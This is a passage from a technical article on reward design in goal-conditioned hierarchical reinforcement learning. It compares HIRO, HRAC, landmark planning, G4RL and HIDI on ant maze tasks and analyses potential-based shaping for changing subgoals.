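The best low-level policy under this reward therefore stays where it is, although it could have reached the subgoal just in time. Setting subgoals more often reduces this problem. For example, the route from (9,0) to (9,2) takes 4 steps and accumulates a distance penalty of 4.7, compared with 8 for standing still. But more frequent subgoals also give the high-level policy more decisions to make.

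HRAC learns which subgoals are close from the agent's own trajectories. It marks two states as adjacent if any recorded trajectory got from one to the other within $k$ steps. It then trains a network to separate adjacent pairs from the rest, and penalizes the high-level policy for choosing subgoals that the network places too far away. HRAC combines trajectories from policies at different stages of training, so one poor policy doesn't determine which pairs count as adjacent. But it also treats a pair as non-adjacent if the agent could get from one state to the other within $k$ steps but hasn't done so yet.

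On four ant tasks, including Ant Maze and Ant Push, HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached higher final performance, averaged over five runs. In Ant Maze, HIRO proposed many more subgoals inside the walls than HRAC did. Both methods reward the low-level policy for straight-line distance, so the difference comes from the choice of subgoals. The theory doesn't cover the Ant Push result, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an ant that has jammed the block can't return to its earlier state.

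Zhang and colleagues also compared HIRO's distance reward with a binary one, which is given only when the low-level policy reaches its subgoal. They rated HIRO with the distance reward as generally the best of the methods they compared with HRAC. In a small grid maze with a dense task reward, the distance version learned very quickly and did about as well as HRAC, while the binary version did worse. HIRO's performance fell sharply in two tasks where the high-level policy received only sparse rewards. A distance reward can train the low-level policy to walk but gives the high-level policy no information about where to send it.

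### Planning over a map

Huang, Liu and Su (2019), in *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching*, replace the high-level policy with a planner. Their low-level policy learns from a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, with hindsight relabelling. Its value estimates therefore approximate the number of steps remaining. They had found that such estimates were reliable for nearby goals but not for distant ones, so the planner uses them only over short distances:

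1. Draw states from past experience, and keep a set of landmarks that are far apart.
2. Estimate the distance between each pair of landmarks, and connect pairs whose distance is below a threshold.
3. Find the shortest path to the goal through these connections.
4. Send the low-level policy to the next landmark on that path.

The table shows success rates in an ant maze of 24 by 24 units, the same size as HIRO's, with dense and sparse rewards.

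| Training steps | Planner, dense | HIRO, dense | Planner, sparse | HIRO, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 1.5 million | 70% | 40% | 45% | 0% |
| 2 million | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

With dense rewards, the planner's main advantage was faster learning, since HIRO had nearly caught up by 2 million steps. With sparse rewards, only the planner learned. HIRO didn't use hindsight relabelling, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead came from the map.

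Landmarks near the edge of the explored area also helped the ant explore. When the ant always started in the same place, these landmarks gradually spread towards the goal, and choosing landmarks at random worked much worse.

A single bad distance estimate in the map can send the planned route through the wall, as happens if the network estimates that (0,0) is 2 steps from (0,2). The planner picks the route with the smallest total distance, so underestimating a distance affects the route much more than overestimating one. Huang and colleagues also had to set by hand how close the agent must come to a landmark before it counts as reached.

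### Graphs and diffusion models since 2025

Zhang, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, use a graph to change the reward itself. Their method, G4RL, can be added to HIRO, HRAC and similar methods. As Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, explains, it stores visited states as nodes and counts how often the agent moves between them. A network learns an embedding $e$ of each state, such that the product of two embeddings predicts the count for that pair, as a share of the largest count. The low-level reward becomes

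$$r=-\lVert s'-g\rVert^2+\alpha_l\;e(s')\cdot e(g)$$

and the high-level policy receives a similar bonus, weighted by $\alpha_h$, for subgoals that the graph connects closely to the current state.

Adding G4RL improved all four methods that Zhang tested, with every curve averaged over 20 runs. It also roughly doubled the training time, but comparing new states with the graph less often removed much of the extra time with little loss in performance. Using bonuses for both policies worked best, and the high-level policy's bonus helped more than the low-level policy's, especially with sparse task rewards.

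The formula may explain why the low-level bonus had less effect. In the two corridors, the agent never moves directly from (0,0) or (10,0) to (0,2), so the network's target is zero for both pairs. The graph term gives the agent no reason to prefer (10,0), although it is 10 steps closer to the subgoal along the corridors. The distance term favors (0,0), where it is −4, over (10,0), where it is −104, so the agent still gets stuck at the wall unless the network happens to generalize helpfully.

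G4RL's connections have no direction, which suits environments where the agent can retrace its steps. Zhang reports improvements in Ant Push too, but says tasks with irreversible moves need more evidence.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2025) focuses on the high-level policy and leaves HIRO's low-level reward unchanged. Its method, HIDI, generates subgoals with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a subgoal over several steps. The model learns from past subgoals, which HIDI relabels much as HIRO does so that they match what the robot can currently do.

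A second model, a Gaussian process, predicts a typical subgoal $\mu$ for each state and the variance $\sigma^2$ of that prediction. Training then pulls a proposed subgoal $g$ towards the prediction with a strength of

$$\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The pull is ten times as strong when the variance is 0.1 as when it is 1. Proposals therefore stay close to familiar subgoals where data are plentiful and can vary more elsewhere. HIDI learned faster and performed better than earlier hierarchical methods. This is further evidence that better subgoals can compensate for a crude low-level reward, but the experiments don't show whether a better reward would also have helped.

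### Four alternatives to HIRO's charge

The table compares the possible rewards in the two corridors, using intervals of 8 steps without discounting. In the first case, the agent is at (7,0) and can just reach its subgoal at (7,2) within the interval. In the second, it is at (0,0), and its subgoal at (0,2) is 22 steps away.

| Low-level reward | Within reach: stay | Within reach: arrive | Too far: stay | Too far: walk 8 steps |
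|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line charge at every step (HIRO) | −16 | −17.8 | −16 | −40.4 |
| 1 for arrival, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-line charge at the end | −2 | 0 | −2 | −8.2 |
| Payment for straight-line progress | 0 | 2 | 0 | −6.2 |
| Route-distance charge at every step | −64 | −28 | −176 | −140 |

A binary reward makes arrival the best outcome, but it gives the agent no reason to move if the subgoal is too far away. Hindsight relabelling can help the low-level policy learn from these failures, but the results in hierarchical agents have been disappointing. When Nachum and colleagues added it to HIRO, learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. They suspect this happened because the low-level policy had to learn to reach almost any state, instead of only the subgoals the high-level policy sets.

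Penalizing distance to the subgoal only at the end of the interval also makes arriving there optimal when the subgoal is within reach, but stopping at the wall remains a local optimum, as it was without subgoals. Sibling Rivalry was designed to address this kind of local optimum, but Trott and colleagues applied it only to the high-level policy in their ant maze.

Rewarding progress again gives the same ranking as penalizing the low-level policy at the end, but it gives the policy feedback after every step. With discounting, the progress reward still needs the factor $\gamma$ from potential-based shaping.

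Only the route-distance penalty favours walking in both columns. The agent has to learn to estimate that distance, for example with a quasimetric network. Subgoals make this easier because the low-level policy needs accurate estimates only over short trips. Huang and colleagues' results support splitting the task this way.

In Ant Push, even an accurate distance for the ant's body isn't enough. HIRO's subgoals describe the ant's position and posture but not where the block should be. An ant in the right place is therefore the same distance from its subgoal whether or not it has jammed the passage with the block on the way. The distance would reflect this mistake only if it depended on the block's position and showed that the task's goal was unreachable from there.

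### Ten for every round trip

Rewarding progress has another problem when subgoals change. Suppose a single agent moves along a line, and its subgoal switches between positions 0 and 5 each time the agent reaches it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each unit of progress and no penalty when the subgoal moves away.

| Event | Progress only | Progress and a charge for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks from 0 to 5 | +5 | +5 |
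| Subgoal moves to 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Agent walks from 5 to 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Subgoal moves to 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total for the round trip | +10 | 0 |

The distance between this agent and its subgoal grows only because the subgoal moves, whereas the agent on the bicycle rode away from its target. With $\gamma=0.99$, walking back and forth forever yields a discounted reward of 100, so a task that ends with a single reward would have to offer more than that to compete.

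Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the policy-invariance theorem to potentials that change over time. The payment for each step must use the old potential for the old state and the new potential for the new state:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$$

If $\Phi(s,g)=-d(s,g)$, replacing the subgoal changes the potential, and the agent pays for that change. Without discounting, the payments add up to

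$$d(s_0,g_0)-d(s_T,g_T)$$

In the example this can never exceed 5, however many trips the agent makes. Computing both terms with the same subgoal removes this limit, because the sum then leaves out the jump between subgoals.

If an episode runs out of time, the potential in the last state must be zero for the guarantee to hold, as Grześ showed for fixed potentials. If the agent chooses the first subgoal, the potential should also start at zero, before that choice. Otherwise, the agent can get a larger total reward by choosing a distant subgoal, which raises $d(s_0,g_0)$.

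### When separate rewards are enough

The round-trip problem arises when the same learner receives the progress rewards and can influence which subgoal comes next. That influence can be indirect, as in the example, where the learner triggers each switch just by reaching the current subgoal.

HIRO avoids this by rewarding the two levels separately. The high-level policy receives only the task's reward, which sending the ant back and forth doesn't increase. The low-level policy can't choose its subgoals, and its critic estimates future reward as if the current subgoal would stay in place, so training doesn't favor actions that would make the high-level policy replace that subgoal.

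Separate policies aren't enough if the low-level critic counts rewards from later subgoals. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* trains its low-level policy on progress towards random goals, and later rewards count towards earlier actions until the simulation resets. Random goals prevent the agent from setting up an alternation between goals that increases its reward, but its position at each switch can still matter. If the next goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, an agent at either end has 2.5 units of progress to collect on average, while one in the middle has 1.25, so the agent would do slightly better to wait at an end. Subtracting the distance added by each goal switch from the reward would remove this advantage.

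A designer can also undo the separation by adding a subgoal term to the high-level reward, as G4RL does. Its bonus is largest for subgoals that the graph connects closely to the current state, so a high-level policy can earn it by proposing easy subgoals without making progress toward the goal. Suppose an episode has 50 high-level decisions and the reward for success is 1. If the weight $\alpha_h$ is above 0.02, the largest possible total bonus exceeds the reward for success. G4RL's good results suggest that this needn't happen in practice, but Zhang says that the weights require careful tuning. HRAC's penalty carries less of this risk because it is zero for every subgoal that its network places within $k$ steps, so the high-level policy gains nothing by choosing a closer one.

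### Proofs, experiments and the choice of subgoal

The safeguards differ in how much support they have:

| Safeguard | Proof | Experiments | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals within $k$ steps | No loss in deterministic tasks | Better than HIRO on ant tasks | The low-level policy takes shortest routes |
| A charge when the subgoal changes | Best policies stay the same | None in the ant mazes | The potential is handled correctly at both ends |
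| Separate rewards for the two levels | None | HIRO succeeds in Ant Maze and Ant Push | Neither level can profit from changing subgoals |
| A map of landmarks | None | Faster than HIRO, and works with sparse rewards | Short distances are accurate |
| Graph bonuses | None | Improve four existing methods | Moves are mostly reversible |
| Diffusion subgoals | Training pulls subgoals towards confident predictions | Better than earlier methods | Past subgoals are worth imitating |

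HRAC's proof is the most relevant to local optima because it justifies removing subgoals that the low-level policy has no time to reach. The proof for switching subgoals shows that the agent can't gain reward endlessly from round trips, but it doesn't help the agent find a route. HIDI's theorem concerns the direction of training and doesn't establish that the predicted subgoals lead to the goal.

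No low-level reward can make up for a bad subgoal. In Ant Push, suppose the high-level policy sets a subgoal 8 units forward, at (0,8). The subgoal is close both in a straight line and in steps, and all the reward functions in the earlier comparison reward the low-level policy for reaching it. As the ant arrives, it pushes the movable block into the passage, where fixed blocks on both sides stop it from being pushed right. The ant can then no longer reach its target, even though the low-level policy reached the subgoal.

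Only the high-level policy can avoid this, and it has to learn how from a task reward that is also based on straight-line distance, so at first moving forward yields more reward. HIRO's 92% success rate shows that a high-level policy can learn to go left anyway, probably because one unusual subgoal moves the ant much farther than random leg movements would. The ant still has to try the left-hand route often enough to discover that it yields more reward in the end.
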